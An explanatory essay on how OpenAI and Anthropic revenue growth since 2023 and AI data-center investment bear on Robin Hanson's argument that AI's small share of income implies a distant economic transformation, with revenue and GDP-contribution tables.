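# How AI Company Revenue Growth Since 2023 Changed the Argument from AI's Small Share of the Economy

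## The argument from AI's small share of income, before 2023

The economic-share argument holds that AI capable of transforming the economy must be far off, because AI and computers earn only a small part of all income and that part has grown slowly. Its best-known proponent is Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who worked as an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993. Hanson developed the argument in blog posts and interviews between 2012 and 2022, when AI products earned very little. From 2023 the revenues of OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies behind the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude, grew several-fold each year, and from 2025 spending on AI data centers contributed noticeably to growth in US gross domestic product (GDP). How much these figures weaken the argument depends on what it originally claimed.

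People often confuse the question of how soon AI will transform the economy with the question of whether the change will be gradual or sudden. The second is known as the question of "takeoff". In a fast takeoff, AI goes from modest to vastly superhuman ability so quickly that the wider economy shows little sign of it beforehand. In a gradual takeoff, AI visibly speeds up the economy for years before it becomes overwhelmingly capable. A gradual takeoff can still be quick by historical standards. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's scheme, as summarized by AI Impacts, a "fast" takeoff lasts minutes to days, a "moderate" one months or years, and a "slow" one decades or centuries, so much of what later writers call slow would be moderate on Bostrom's scale.

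AI companies often report run-rate revenue, while statistical agencies measure value added. Run-rate revenue is recent revenue, usually one month's, scaled up to a year. A company that takes in $100 million in June has a run rate of $1.2 billion, whatever it earned from January to May. Value added is a firm's sales minus what it buys from other firms. If an AI company sells $10 billion of services, pays $6 billion to cloud providers and buys nothing else, its value added is $4 billion. GDP is the sum of value added, so dividing a company's sales by GDP overstates its share of the economy.

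### From income shares to a century or more

Hanson gave the fullest version of the argument in *Robin Hanson on Predicting the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a Future of Life Institute podcast episode that came out on 24 November 2022, six days before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

1. Most income in the world economy pays human workers, and mostly pays for their minds.
2. The fraction that pays for computers and software has risen over the past 50 to 70 years, but slowly, and it is still small.
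3. Innovation rarely comes in big jumps, so the slow trend will probably go on.
4. Machines will therefore need a century or more to overtake human workers.

Hanson's milestone was the point at which income going to computers and software matches or exceeds income going to human workers. This is a sensible marker because people would want to have insurance against losing their wages by then. In *Why not wait on AI risk?*, Hanson (2022) put AI's contribution to the economy at under 5% at the time, with a long way to go before it could be large.

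From there, Hanson estimated a date by comparing how far machines have come in the last 20 years with how far they still have to go. If the remaining distance is five times the distance covered, the estimate is another 100 years. Hanson told the Future of Life Institute that five was only an illustration, and that his own past attempts had given several centuries.

Those attempts go back to Hanson's 2012 blog post *AI Progress Estimate*. He guessed that the parts of AI he knew best had covered 5 to 10% of the distance to human-level ability in 20 years, without noticeable acceleration. A few AI veterans at a conference he attended roughly agreed. At that pace, the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years, but Hanson concluded only that it would take at least a century, and maybe a great many centuries.

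Hanson based the estimate of a century on researchers' impressions of progress in ability, not on income data, and then applied it to a milestone about income. Ability and income could grow at quite different rates, since a machine that does 90% of a job may earn nothing if an employer still has to pay a person to do the last 10%. The impressions were also few and varied widely. Over the following years Hanson added answers ranging from under 1% (robotic grasping) to 20% (natural language processing), plus a few fields where machines had already passed people. In 2016 Henry Kautz put progress on language at 10%, with a noticeable acceleration in the previous five years, and a roboticist reported an acceleration over the same period. Others, in vision and constraint reasoning, saw progress slowing.

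Hanson expected the old pace to continue because he thought innovation was seldom "lumpy". In his view, it consists mostly of small improvements, with a bigger one now and then. He made this case at length in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, an interview from September 2019. His evidence included academic citations, where the most-cited papers account for a fairly small fraction of the total in every field, and the speed and efficiency of the best locomotives since about 1800, which rose without any jump that dwarfed the rest. He conceded that AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat top human players at Go, was a lump, but thought it no bigger than others in 70 years of computing.

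Lumpiness determines how likely AI is to arrive much earlier than forecast. If the average forecast is 200 years and the whole advance depends on one breakthrough, there is a half-percent chance of it next year and every year after. If the advance is the sum of thousands of small steps, it will take perhaps 10% more or less than 200 years, and there is almost no chance of it arriving in the next five. Hanson thought the second case was much closer to the truth. He also pointed out that bursts of excitement about AI had occurred roughly every 30 years since the early 20th century, each with impressive demonstrations, and that none had led to the revolution its enthusiasts expected.

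Hanson did present the extrapolation as conditional on nothing upsetting it, and he named three things that could: a collapse of civilization, a break in the trend of AI progress, and the arrival of brain emulations, which are computer copies of human brains that he expected would make the economy double every month or faster.

### Four signs of a break

Hanson offered four ways to tell when the trend behind his forecast had ended, one of which was to watch asset prices. If investors expected a new and unusually valuable kind of computing, they would bid up suitable computers, the firms likely to own the software, and the wages of people who could build it. In 2022, Hanson judged that technology shares had moved less over the previous ten years than during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s. The test is noisy, since Hanson himself considered the dot-com boom a false alarm and acknowledged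 that even a 5% chance of Google becoming the pivotal company could shift its share price substantially.

Another sign was growth in the whole economy. Hanson pictured nested circles, with deep learning inside machine learning, then AI, computers, technology and the economy, and argued that anyone who expects an economy-wide effect should look for it in the outer circles. He considered paying customers the most direct sign. People were excited about GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and about programs that generate images, so he asked whether anyone would pay to use them. He had bet a colleague that such revenue would stay under a billion dollars.

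The remaining sign, job automation, is the only one on which Hanson had done a statistical study. *Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis* (Scholl and Hanson, 2019) used O*NET, a US database in which experts rate occupations on many features, including how automated each one is. The study used 1,505 reports on 832 types of job from 1999 to 2019 to look for what predicted automation. Pay, employment and two published measures of "vulnerability" to automation explained about 15% of the variation between jobs. The 25 best job features explained about 55%, and they were mundane. The strongest was whether the speed of equipment sets the pace of the work, Hanson wrote in *No Recent Automation Revolution*. The best predictors did not change over the 20 years, and jobs that became more automated saw no change, on average, in pay or number of workers.

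A new kind of automation would probably have reached new kinds of jobs, so the unchanged predictors are decent evidence that no such automation had spread by 2019. A separate U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics analysis looked at the occupations that writers on automation most often name as threatened, and also found little support for the idea that job loss was accelerating in general.

The finding on the total amount of automation is much weaker. Average ratings hardly moved, but in *Automation*, a summary of the study, Hanson admitted that the experts' standards may have drifted. If what counted as "highly automated" in 1999 looked ordinary by 2019, automation could have increased greatly without raising the ratings. The ratings also cover every kind of automation, and Hanson told AI Impacts that most of it has nothing to do with AI research, so a small, fast-growing contribution from deep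 learning would have been very hard to see in them. In May 2025 Hanson reported that five more years of ratings changed the results little.

### A low level and a slow rate

The argument depends on AI's share of income being low and rising slowly. The slow rise matters far more, because a low share alone gives no reason to think that AI is a long way from earning a large one. In a hypothetical case where AI earns 0.1% of all income, its share would reach 50% in about 1,000 years if it gained 0.05 percentage points a year, in about 90 years if it doubled every decade, and in less than six years if it tripled every year. The last figure is so short because the share has to grow 500-fold, and six triplings multiply it by 729. Tripling should not be expected to continue until AI earns most income, so the useful question about a fast-growing share is when and why its growth will slow.

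It also matters how broad a category one measures. Suppose computers and software as a whole take 5% of income, including 0.1% of income that goes to a new kind of AI. If the new AI's share triples yearly while the rest stays constant, the total rises from 5% to 5.2%, then 5.8%, 7.6% and 13%. For the first year or two, someone tracking the total would correctly report a small and slowly rising share.

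In *Lognormal Jobs*, Hanson replied to people who reason from exponential growth. He asked readers to imagine that each job needs a certain amount of computing power before a computer can take it over, and that these amounts follow a lognormal distribution, meaning that their logarithms form a bell curve. Exponential growth in computing power is a steady rise on the logarithmic scale, so computers would displace workers at a roughly constant rate. Hanson thought this was more or less what history shows.

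The model explains well why decades of exponential progress in chips did not produce exponential unemployment. But the rate of automation it gives is not quite constant, because a bell curve is thin at the edges and thick in the middle. If computers have taken over 2% of jobs, moving one standard deviation along the scale brings the total to about 15%, a gain of 13 percentage points. Moving the same distance again brings it to about 48%, a gain of 33 points. Someone who projected the early pace forward would therefore badly underestimate what came next. Econlib (2011) raised this objection early, in response to an interview in which Hanson had described automation as slowly chipping away at human jobs. It argued that the bottom of a long S-curve can look like a straight line.

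Later work gives some support to Hanson's sense of the historical pace. The economists Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate that around 2% of the tasks not yet automated become automated each year. At that rate, half of today's remaining tasks would be automated in 34 years and 90% in about 114, which is close to Hanson's century. They call the measurement "heroic", and it describes past automation, while the dispute is over whether AI will keep to that pace.

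### Whether output must rise first

Everything so far depends on the assumption that AI will earn a great deal of money before it transforms the world. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made that assumption testable. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) defined a slow takeoff, here called gradual, as one in which world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. Hanson estimates that output now doubles roughly every 15 years, which is growth of under 5% a year, so even Christiano's gradual takeoff would be the fastest growth in history by a wide margin.

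Christiano reasoned that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so someone would have a very powerful AI before anyone had an incredibly powerful one. People would use the earlier system to make money, and the economy should therefore already be changing in unusual ways by the time the strongest systems arrive.

On 14 September 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had argued with Hanson about sudden AI takeoff for over a decade, responded line by line to Christiano's post in an exchange published as Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). He expected "world GDP to stay on trend up until the world ends abruptly", partly because institutions would limit AI's economic effect. Scientists can already design a vaccine in a day, he wrote, and bureaucracy causes the rest of the delay, so an AI that designs one in an hour adds almost nothing to output. He argued that regulation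 and slow adoption would keep useful AI from showing up in GDP until some system became capable enough to bypass those obstacles.

The other part of Yudkowsky's argument was that small differences in a technology's design can make enormous differences in results, so a system that is almost good enough may earn far less than one that is. He estimated that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's machinery, yet they have far less than 10% of humanity's effect on the world. Similarly, a nuclear pile dies out if each neutron produces 0.999 new ones but runs away if each produces 1.001. Christiano had anticipated the chimpanzee example, arguing that evolution was not trying to make chimpanzees useful, whereas AI companies will try to make every model as useful as they can. That seems a fair answer, though it does less to address the point about regulation. Yudkowsky granted that early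 systems might make some money, say from translation, without changing the outcome, so modest AI revenue would not have refuted him. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

The post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* pointed out a quirk of the doubling test, which is that AI could improve steadily for years and barely affect GDP until it was about to transform it. The discussion of the post included a simple case in which AI is a perfect substitute for human labor, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. World output first doubles within a year when AI output goes from equaling human output to three times as much. Four years before that year begins, AI output is about 1% of human output. Total output roughly doubles over those four years, and ordinary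 growth in human output makes up the small shortfall, so the takeoff just qualifies as gradual. If AI output quadruples every year instead, the takeoff doesn't qualify, because the first one-year doubling begins when AI output is only half of human output. In both cases, AI's share of output is tiny four years before the first one-year doubling begins.

Hanson and Christiano therefore agreed that the change would probably be gradual, and Hanson expected a long wait because he estimated that the pace would be slow. Yudkowsky thought the share of income gave almost no information about the date, since it could be just as small a month before the end as a century before.

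## Revenue growth from 2023 to 2025 and the billion-dollar bet

In November 2022, Hanson asked whether anyone would pay for programs like GPT-3. He had already bet Alex Tabarrok, another economist at George Mason University, that revenue from GPT-3 and similar products would not pass $1 billion.

Hanson was vague about the deadline. He told the Future of Life Institute that the revenue had to appear "in the next 10 years, I guess". Users of the forecasting site Metaculus estimated his chances using a much earlier deadline. Under the terms in *Will Robin Hanson win a bet that the GPT line of language models…*, he would win if the GPT models earned less than $1 billion from customers before 2025. The earlier date is probably right. According to *Hyperbolic takeoff*, an entry in a Metaculus essay contest, the median forecast was $1 billion of GPT revenue over four to five years, which fits the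 period from GPT-3's release in mid-2020 to the end of 2024. A median equal to the threshold also implies even odds, which matches the odds of about 50-50 that Hanson gave in the interview.

The even odds seem to have favored Tabarrok, given how little OpenAI was earning. Users of the prediction market Manifold quoted a Reuters figure of $28 million for OpenAI's 2022 revenue. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, likewise estimates that GPT-3 brought in at most tens of millions of dollars a year. At the 2022 pace, OpenAI would have earned about another $56 million by the deadline.

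After ChatGPT's release, OpenAI's run rate reached $1 billion by August 2023, so the company was taking in more every eleven days than in all of 2022. Its revenue from that month on would have totaled more than $1 billion by around March 2024, nine months before the deadline. Sherwood News' *The AI revenue race heats up* cites Bloomberg's figure of $3.7 billion for 2024 alone. By the time the Metaculus question closed, its 360 forecasters gave Hanson a 0.1% chance. Tabarrok won easily and would have won under either deadline.

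Hanson told the Future of Life Institute in advance that a billion dollars "is tiny in the world economy", and that people who are unsure whether a technology will earn that much are not talking about a revolution. The sum is about 0.001% of world output. Because it is so small, a win for Hanson would have been good evidence that the excitement about language models was unfounded, but his loss shows only that customers would pay for the models. That was the easiest to satisfy of his four signs of a break in the trend.

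Hanson lost the bet by a wide margin, which is more awkward for him than the loss itself. He thought that two more years might not be enough to earn a billion dollars, and in 2024 OpenAI earned that much about every three months. He also thought that progress seldom comes in lumps, but OpenAI's revenue jumped from $28 million a year to a $1 billion run rate within eight months. That was only one company's revenue, though, and revenue can jump without a similar jump in AI ability. A Manifold user commenting on *When will OpenAI's revenue run rate exceed $10B?* estimated that about $2 billion of a $3 billion run rate came from ChatGPT, and the rest from selling developers access to the models, which was how OpenAI had sold GPT-3. Much of the growth came from turning a language model into a product that ordinary people would subscribe to.

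### Run-rate revenue through 2025

OpenAI and Anthropic were private companies throughout this period, so their revenue figures come from occasional company statements and press reports. Manifold's *Will OpenAI reach $12B annualized revenue by end of 2025?* lists the dates when OpenAI passed its first few billions, and its users were betting on the next ones. Paoli (2025) reported in Fortune's *Mark Cuban says OpenAI 'earned every penny' of the $10 billion* that OpenAI reached $10 billion in June 2025. That figure left out licensing revenue from Microsoft and large one-time deals, according to another news report quoted by the programmer Simon Willison in *OpenAI hits $10 billion in annual recurring revenue fueled by ChatGPT growth*. A commenter on *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, a LessWrong post about a different bet, quotes OpenAI's own figure for the end of 2025.

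| Date | OpenAI's run-rate revenue | Source |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | $1 billion | Manifold |
| February 2024 | $2 billion | Manifold |
| June 2024 | $3.4 billion | Manifold |
| End of 2024 | about $5.5 billion | Willison |
| June 2025 | $10 billion | Paoli |
| August 2025 | $13 billion | You and Bye |
| End of 2025 | $20 billion | *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* |

The same LessWrong commenter cites CNBC for OpenAI's 2025 revenue of $13.1 billion, about a third below its year-end run rate of $20 billion.

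Anthropic started later than OpenAI and grew faster. Its run rate rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025, according to You and Bye. Epoch AI fitted an exponential curve to each company's figures, starting when the company first reported $1 billion, and found growth of about 3.4 times a year for OpenAI and 10 times a year for Anthropic. The curves fit very closely, though there was weak evidence that Anthropic's growth had slowed to about 7 times a year after July 2025. Epoch AI compiled the data mostly from media reports, so some dates and amounts may be slightly off.

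Some of Anthropic's growth came from catching up with a larger rival, so You and Bye prefer to add the two companies' run rates together. The combined run rate tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025, ending the year at about $30 billion. Technology companies with over $1 billion in revenue very rarely even double it in a year. The combined growth rate also rose in 2025, although growth normally slows as a company gets bigger.

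People who followed the industry closely did not expect revenue to grow this fast. In Metaculus' *What will be the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported annualized revenues* (2024), which opened that December, the median forecast for the end of 2025 was $15.7 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic reached nearly twice that, not counting xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Only seven people made forecasts, but they were forecasting just a year ahead and already knew about the growth of 2023 and 2024.

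### From revenue to a share of the economy

US GDP is about $30 trillion a year, so a combined run rate of $30 billion equals 0.1% of it. The same run rate is about 0.03% of world output, which is somewhat over $110 trillion. Both percentages are rough, and their errors are in different directions.

Using a run rate overstates the share. OpenAI's year-end run rate equals 0.067% of US GDP, while its booked revenue equals 0.044%.

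OpenAI and Anthropic also sell to customers worldwide. Comparing their total sales with US GDP can still show AI's share of American production, because exports count toward GDP, but it overstates how much of their money Americans spend on AI. Comparing worldwide sales with world output avoids this mismatch.

Revenue overstates value added too, since OpenAI pays other companies for a great deal of computing. It was also on track to lose $5 billion, according to a New York Times report cited by Sherwood News. OpenAI's own contribution to GDP could therefore be much smaller than its sales. But Hanson's argument is about all the income that goes to computers and software, including what OpenAI pays data centers, so those payments should not be subtracted. The costs to subtract are those that have little to do with computing, such as office rent and legal fees, plus chips made abroad if the comparison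 is with US GDP.

Adding up the sales of more companies leads to double counting. Suppose a programmer pays $20 for a coding app, the app's maker pays Anthropic $15 of that to use its model, and Anthropic pays a cloud provider $10 of that. Together, the three companies report $45 in sales, although the customer spent only $20. Estimates of the whole "AI market" often double count in this way. The total for OpenAI and Anthropic mostly avoids the problem because neither is a major customer of the other.

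The largest omission is the AI income of other companies, above all Google, Microsoft and Meta. Some of it is hard to identify even in principle. If a better model helps Meta choose advertisements more effectively, the gain shows up as advertising revenue. The research firm Exponential View, cited by You and Bye, estimates that the whole generative AI market in 2026 is about twice the combined sales of OpenAI and Anthropic. If the ratio was similar at the end of 2025, the share of US GDP would be closer to 0.2%.

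Growth is so fast that these errors have little effect on when AI would reach a given share of the economy. If the share triples every year, starting from half or double 0.1% moves that date by less than eight months. A change in the growth rate matters more. If the share only doubles every year, going from 0.1% to 10% takes almost seven years instead of about four.

The revenue figures also don't show what the new spending replaces. If a company cancels $1 million of ordinary software subscriptions and spends the money on Claude, AI's share of income rises but the share of computers and software stays the same. If the company spends the money on Claude instead of hiring, both shares rise, and only this case brings Hanson's milestone closer.

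### Hanson's position after the bet

Soon after ChatGPT came out, Hanson restated his forecast in *AI Risk Again*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He wrote that if past trends continue, the world economy will probably enter a transition sometime in the next few centuries. He expected the transition to last roughly a decade, which is very quick by historical standards, and to leave an economy that doubles every few months or faster.

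He kept to this view in a July 2024 debate with Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates and thinks AI may soon kill everyone. By then OpenAI's revenue had settled the bet. Hanson said the most relevant measure was still the percentage of jobs that machines can do more cheaply than people, or the percentage of the economy that goes to AI and other computer automation. He considered it "not at all crazy" that people would still be better at some jobs in 2100.

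Shapira prefers to track what he calls optimization power, meaning how many kinds of problems AI can solve and how well. His example was Waymo's self-driving cars, which he believed were around ten times safer than human drivers in San Francisco, though they had not yet put many drivers out of work. He objected that the data for Hanson's measure would come too late to act on. In a sudden takeoff, the figures that would convince Hanson might arrive "over the course of a year, a month, a day".

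Like Yudkowsky's argument, this objection is about how suddenly the change would come and gives no reason to expect it soon. Hanson answered that he would need a theory of why something other than the economic trend was going to matter, and a reason to believe that theory. That is fair, because optimization power has no agreed unit and nobody can say how much would be dangerous. Revenue data at least arrive sooner than data on jobs, because customers can buy a tool long before employers reorganize work around it. In a gradual takeoff, that lead could give years of warning.

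Shapira had a better point about the history behind Hanson's method. Hanson identifies a few great accelerations in the past and measures the most recent eras by world output, but he measures the period before humans by the size of animal brains, because in hindsight that trend foreshadowed what came next. If the informative trend changed at an earlier transition, it could change again, and AI's share of income might be the wrong thing to watch. Hanson replied that he was happy to leave out everything before the human era. This makes his measure consistent, but it also removes the case in which economic data would have given no warning.

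They also disagreed about diffusion, the spread of an existing technology to more users and uses. Hanson said growth has usually depended more on diffusion than on invention. Shapira responded that one giant AI could pass an idea from one part of itself to another in under a millisecond. Even then, someone would still have to rebuild the factories and offices that use the idea.

Hanson made diffusion the center of his case in *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow*, a 2025 post on Overcoming Bias. "GPT" in the title stands for general-purpose technology, meaning one that many industries adopt. Hanson wrote that steam, electricity and personal computers all took decades to have a large effect because businesses had to reorganize their processes and invest in other things to go with them. During the dot-com boom, economists who knew this history predicted that the internet would also take a long time,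 and he thinks they were basically right. He expected the AI boom to end in a bust "soon", as earlier booms in shares and automation had around 1929, 1973 and 2000.

Hanson did not mention the bet in the post, but he acknowledged that millions of people were paying roughly $10 a month for language models. Ten million such customers would bring in $1.2 billion a year, more than the amount he had bet against. He said the real question was about a much larger impact, such as one big enough to show up in GDP growth or the share of people in work.

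Hanson's "decades" refers to an easier milestone than his earlier forecasts of a century or more. He could hold both views at once, because AI could noticeably raise GDP growth long before machines earned as much as human workers. His argument changed, however, from extrapolating a slow trend in what computers can do and earn. In his 2025 post, the delay comes from the businesses that have to adopt AI, so the argument would apply even if AI improved very quickly.

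Hanson quoted an objection from MIT economist Andrew McAfee, who expects generative AI to spread faster than earlier technologies because people can get it over the internet and use it in plain language. Hanson answered that adding economic value takes far more than easy access and use, and that many companies had found it hard. The revenue figures support McAfee on how fast customers will start paying, but they are much weaker evidence of how fast those customers will reorganize, which Hanson expects to take decades.

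Commenters on Overcoming Bias raised the stronger objection that AI could do much of the reorganizing itself. Electric motors could not redesign the factories that used them, so if AI can redesign a business, the earlier technologies are a poor guide to how quickly businesses will reorganize around it. One reply was that AI was nowhere near able to do such work. Another commenter applied Hanson's test of asset prices, noting that investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion and all other private AI companies at perhaps $200 billion. To the commenter, this seemed too little if investors expected an industrial revolution within ten years. OpenAI's annualized revenue was then below $10 billion, and it passed that level in June.

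## AI investment and US economic growth, 2025 to 2026

In his 2025 post, Hanson said that what mattered was an impact large enough to show up in GDP growth. By the middle of that year AI was contributing to GDP growth, though mostly through spending on building data centers. Estimates of this spending's share of US growth, for all or part of 2025, range from zero to more than 90%. Most of the disagreement is over whether to subtract imports and which spending to count as AI.

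### How a kind of spending contributes to growth

GDP is the sum of consumer spending, investment, government spending and exports, minus imports. Statisticians subtract imports because the other figures include foreign goods, which are not part of American production. Each kind of spending contributes to GDP growth by roughly its share of GDP times its growth rate. If consumer spending is two-thirds of GDP and grows by 1.5%, it contributes one percentage point.

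In a hypothetical country with a GDP of $10 trillion, spending on data centers rises from $200 billion to $300 billion in a year. Data centers started at 2% of GDP and grew by 50%, so they add one percentage point to GDP growth. If $80 billion of the increase goes to imported chips, the rise in imports subtracts 0.8 points, leaving 0.2. If spending stays at $300 billion the next year, data centers add nothing to growth, even though spending is still at its record level.

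Headlines often give AI investment's contribution as a percentage of total GDP growth, which also depends on how the rest of the economy is doing. A contribution of half a percentage point is 50% of growth when GDP grows by 1%, but 12.5% when it grows by 4%.

### Estimates before and after imports

On 30 July 2025, the research firm Renaissance Macro posted on X that AI capital spending had added more to GDP growth so far that year than consumer spending had. *Spending on AI data centers is so massive…* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reported that the firm defined AI capital spending as information processing equipment and software, including imports. Consumers were still spending far more than data center builders, but their spending was growing slowly. Fortune (2025) reported a similar calculation by the Harvard economist Jason Furman, who found that without those categories, GDP would have grown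 at an annual rate of 0.1% in the first half of 2025. According to Gizmodo, they accounted for 92% of GDP growth in that period.

Not all of that spending was on AI. James Knightley of the bank ING points out that information processing equipment includes medical instruments and photocopiers. In *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?* (2026), he prefers to count only computers, software and data center construction, though this still includes ordinary office computers.

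In the Economic Policy Institute's *An Overview of the Macroeconomics of AI in the U.S.*, economist Josh Bivens examined how much of the contribution was unusual. He counted data center and power construction, information processing equipment, software, and research and development, which contributed 0.76 percentage points to growth in the first half of 2025. The same categories had contributed about 0.4 points in an average year from 2007 to 2019, before the AI boom, so only the remaining 0.35 points or so could reasonably count as the effect of AI. Data center construction had grown by about 40% in a year but was only 0.1% of GDP, so it contributed just 0.04 points. Bivens added that a third or more of the equipment might be imported, which would reduce the total further, but he did not calculate by how much.

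Pantheon Macroeconomics (2025) estimated that AI capital spending, net of technology imports, raised annualized growth in the first half of 2025 by about 0.3 points. Jan Hatzius, Goldman Sachs's chief economist, said that AI investment contributed "basically zero" to growth in 2025 as a whole. Morningstar's *5 myths about AI's economic impact, and what the data actually shows* says this view may be the consensus among more sophisticated observers, but disputes it.

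Federal Reserve Board economists Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) published their full method in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*. They added the contributions of software, data centers, power facilities and computers, then subtracted net imports of computers and parts. The results reported by Axios (2026) differ greatly between two consecutive quarters.

| Estimate | Period | Before subtracting imports | After |
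|---|---|---|---|
| Furman | First half of 2025 | 92% of growth | not given |
| Bivens | First half of 2025 | 0.76 points | not given |
| Pantheon Macroeconomics | First half of 2025 | not given | about 0.3 points |
| Hatzius | 2025 | not given | "basically zero" |
| Soto and colleagues | Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.75 points | 0.14 points |
| Soto and colleagues | First quarter of 2026 | about 1.2 points | 0.73 points |
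| Knightley | Year to second quarter of 2026 | 44% of growth | 36% of growth |

Net of imports, AI investment probably added at most a few tenths of a percentage point to growth in 2025, and seems to have added more in 2026. The 0.73 points in the first quarter of 2026 were about a third of that quarter's 2.1% growth, close to the share Knightley gave for the year to June.

The import correction is rough. Soto and colleagues subtract only computers and parts, but computer hardware makes up about half of AI-related imports, according to research by Michael Waugh of the Minneapolis Fed cited by Axios. The rest includes electrical equipment, networking gear and cooling systems. Price changes also complicate the correction. Knightley found that technology imports had tripled in dollar terms in two years, to $60 billion a month, but part of the increase came from a surge in chip prices, which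 he had to remove before estimating the effect on real growth. Soto and colleagues also don't deduct what software and computers would have contributed in a normal year, which Bivens estimates is a large part of the total.

These figures don't show how fast the economy would have grown without AI. Business investment outside technology was lower than a year earlier in each of the six quarters from late 2024 to early 2026, and Knightley suspects that the AI boom took money away from it. If so, some of AI's contribution replaced other investment. But rising technology shares also made their owners richer and encouraged them to spend. Pantheon Macroeconomics thought this spending added about as much to growth in early 2025 as the capital spending did.

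### Capital spending is not income from AI

Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta together forecast $364 billion of capital spending for 2025, according to Lichtenberg. This was about 12 times the combined run-rate revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of that year. Some of the $364 billion had little to do with AI. Amazon, the largest spender, also builds warehouses. Servers and networking equipment made up only about a third of its property and equipment at the end of 2025.

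Even the part that was spent on AI is capital spending, while Hanson tracked income. Capital spending depends on what companies expect AI to earn and on what the equipment costs. If a company buys a server for $100,000 and rents it out for $30,000 a year, its capital spending on the server is $100,000 in the first year and zero afterward, while the server earns $30,000 every year, or nothing if nobody wants to rent it.

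Capital spending is better evidence on asset prices, one of Hanson's four signs of a break in the trend, because investors have bid up the price of the computers that AI needs. But by Bivens's measure, technology investment contributed more to growth during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s than it did in early 2025. Railroads are a larger precedent. The blogger Paul Kedrosky, whom Lichtenberg quotes, estimated in 2025 that spending on AI data centers, as a share of GDP, was about 20% of the railroads' peak and rising quickly. Spending on that scale shows that investors have high expectations, as they did in the 1990s.

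### Growth, productivity and wages in 2026

US GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026 (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*), revised up from the government's first estimate of 3.4%. Software accounted for much of the upward revision to investment, which *US revises third-quarter growth up to 4.3 pc* (IANS, 2026) attributes mainly to new data on software prices. Business investment in equipment grew at an annual rate of 21.8%, while net exports took 3.21 percentage points off growth, according to *US Third-Quarter GDP Growth Revised Sharply Up to 4.3%* (Niu, 2026, in Chinese).

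The fast third quarter of 2025 is weak evidence that US growth is accelerating. Growth was 0.2% in the fourth quarter, 2.1% in the first quarter of 2026 and 2.2% in the second, so the average over the four quarters was about 2.2%. The average from the end of 2019 to the end of 2024 was 2.4%. Christiano's gradual takeoff would require growth of about 19% a year.

Productivity has improved more clearly. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher than a year before. In July, Axios put growth over the previous year at 2.5%, compared with a 20-year average of 1.6%. Ernie Tedeschi, chief economist at the payments company Stripe, doubts that AI is the main cause. He found that output per unit of labor and capital combined had barely changed, and that companies were mostly getting more out of equipment they already had, for instance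 by running factories longer. Industries that use a lot of AI had faster productivity growth, but they also had it before the pandemic.

Employee pay and benefits were a record-low 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, and 2026 may become the first year below half since records began in 1929, the International Business Times reported in December. Hanson's milestone requires workers' share of income to fall, but the income they lose can go to the owners of anything, including land, patents and oil wells. The timing doesn't point clearly to AI either. Bivens noted that in 2024 and 2025, as companies adopted AI, workers outside finance regained about two of the five percentage points of corporate income they had lost to profits since 2019.

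There are also some signs of AI's effects in the job market. Companies named AI as a reason for 112,713 announced job cuts, 24% of the total, according to figures from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray and Christmas, cited by Knightley. The firm cautions that blaming AI for layoffs can please investors. Soto and colleagues concluded in July that the economy was in "a buildout phase", with no broad displacement of workers so far.

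The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* combines 12 such measures into a test of whether explosive growth is beginning. In the update of 1 July 2026, two measures gave strong evidence that it was, four gave mild evidence, six were neutral and none pointed the other way. The researchers saw "no decisive evidence of transformation at present".

| Rating | Indicators |
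|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and R&D as a share of business assets |
| Mild | Real interest rates; computing equipment's share of all equipment; software's share of software and R&D; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Output growth; labor productivity; total factor productivity; energy consumption; two measures of capital's share along supply chains |

Even the two strong ratings are little evidence of an effect from AI. The researchers fit a trend to each indicator, usually from 1997 to 2019, and simulate how far it might have moved from its 2010 level by now. A rating is strong if the indicator is above 95% of the simulations, and mild if it is above 80%. Because the comparison is with 2010, an indicator can get a strong rating by rising at its old pace, without any change since ChatGPT's release. The researchers describe both strong indicators as continuing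 their historical upward trends. They chose this rule deliberately, because a long rise in capital's share may be part of a transformation. The measures that would change most in a takeoff, output and productivity growth, were neutral. Interest rates were also neutral in an earlier version, so the slight movement since then has been toward transformation.

### Falling prices and the size of the AI economy

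All these figures might not show a huge increase in the use of AI if its price falls fast enough. An industry's share of the economy is its price times its quantity, divided by GDP. If people use 16 times as much AI and each unit costs a sixteenth as much, they spend the same amount and AI's share doesn't change. Something like this happened with semiconductors, which improved enormously for decades while their share of GDP stayed modest.

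Korinek and McKelvey (2026) tried to measure the quantity directly in *Measuring the AI Economy*. Anton Korinek is an economist at the University of Virginia and the Peterson Institute for International Economics, and he did this research in those roles. He also works at the Anthropic Institute, part of a company with an interest in how large AI looks. Patrick McKelvey works at the Bank of Canada.

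One estimate of "AI GDP" starts with the electricity that US data centers use for AI and values the computing it could power at rental prices. This gives $37 billion in 2023, $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025. The estimate then treats all AI activity as if it took place on an island that imports its electricity and labor. The island's output in 2025 was $164 billion of AI services and $110 billion of model training, which the estimate counts as investment. Subtracting about $23 billion for electricity and labor leaves an AI GDP of about $250 billion, or roughly 0.8% of US GDP.

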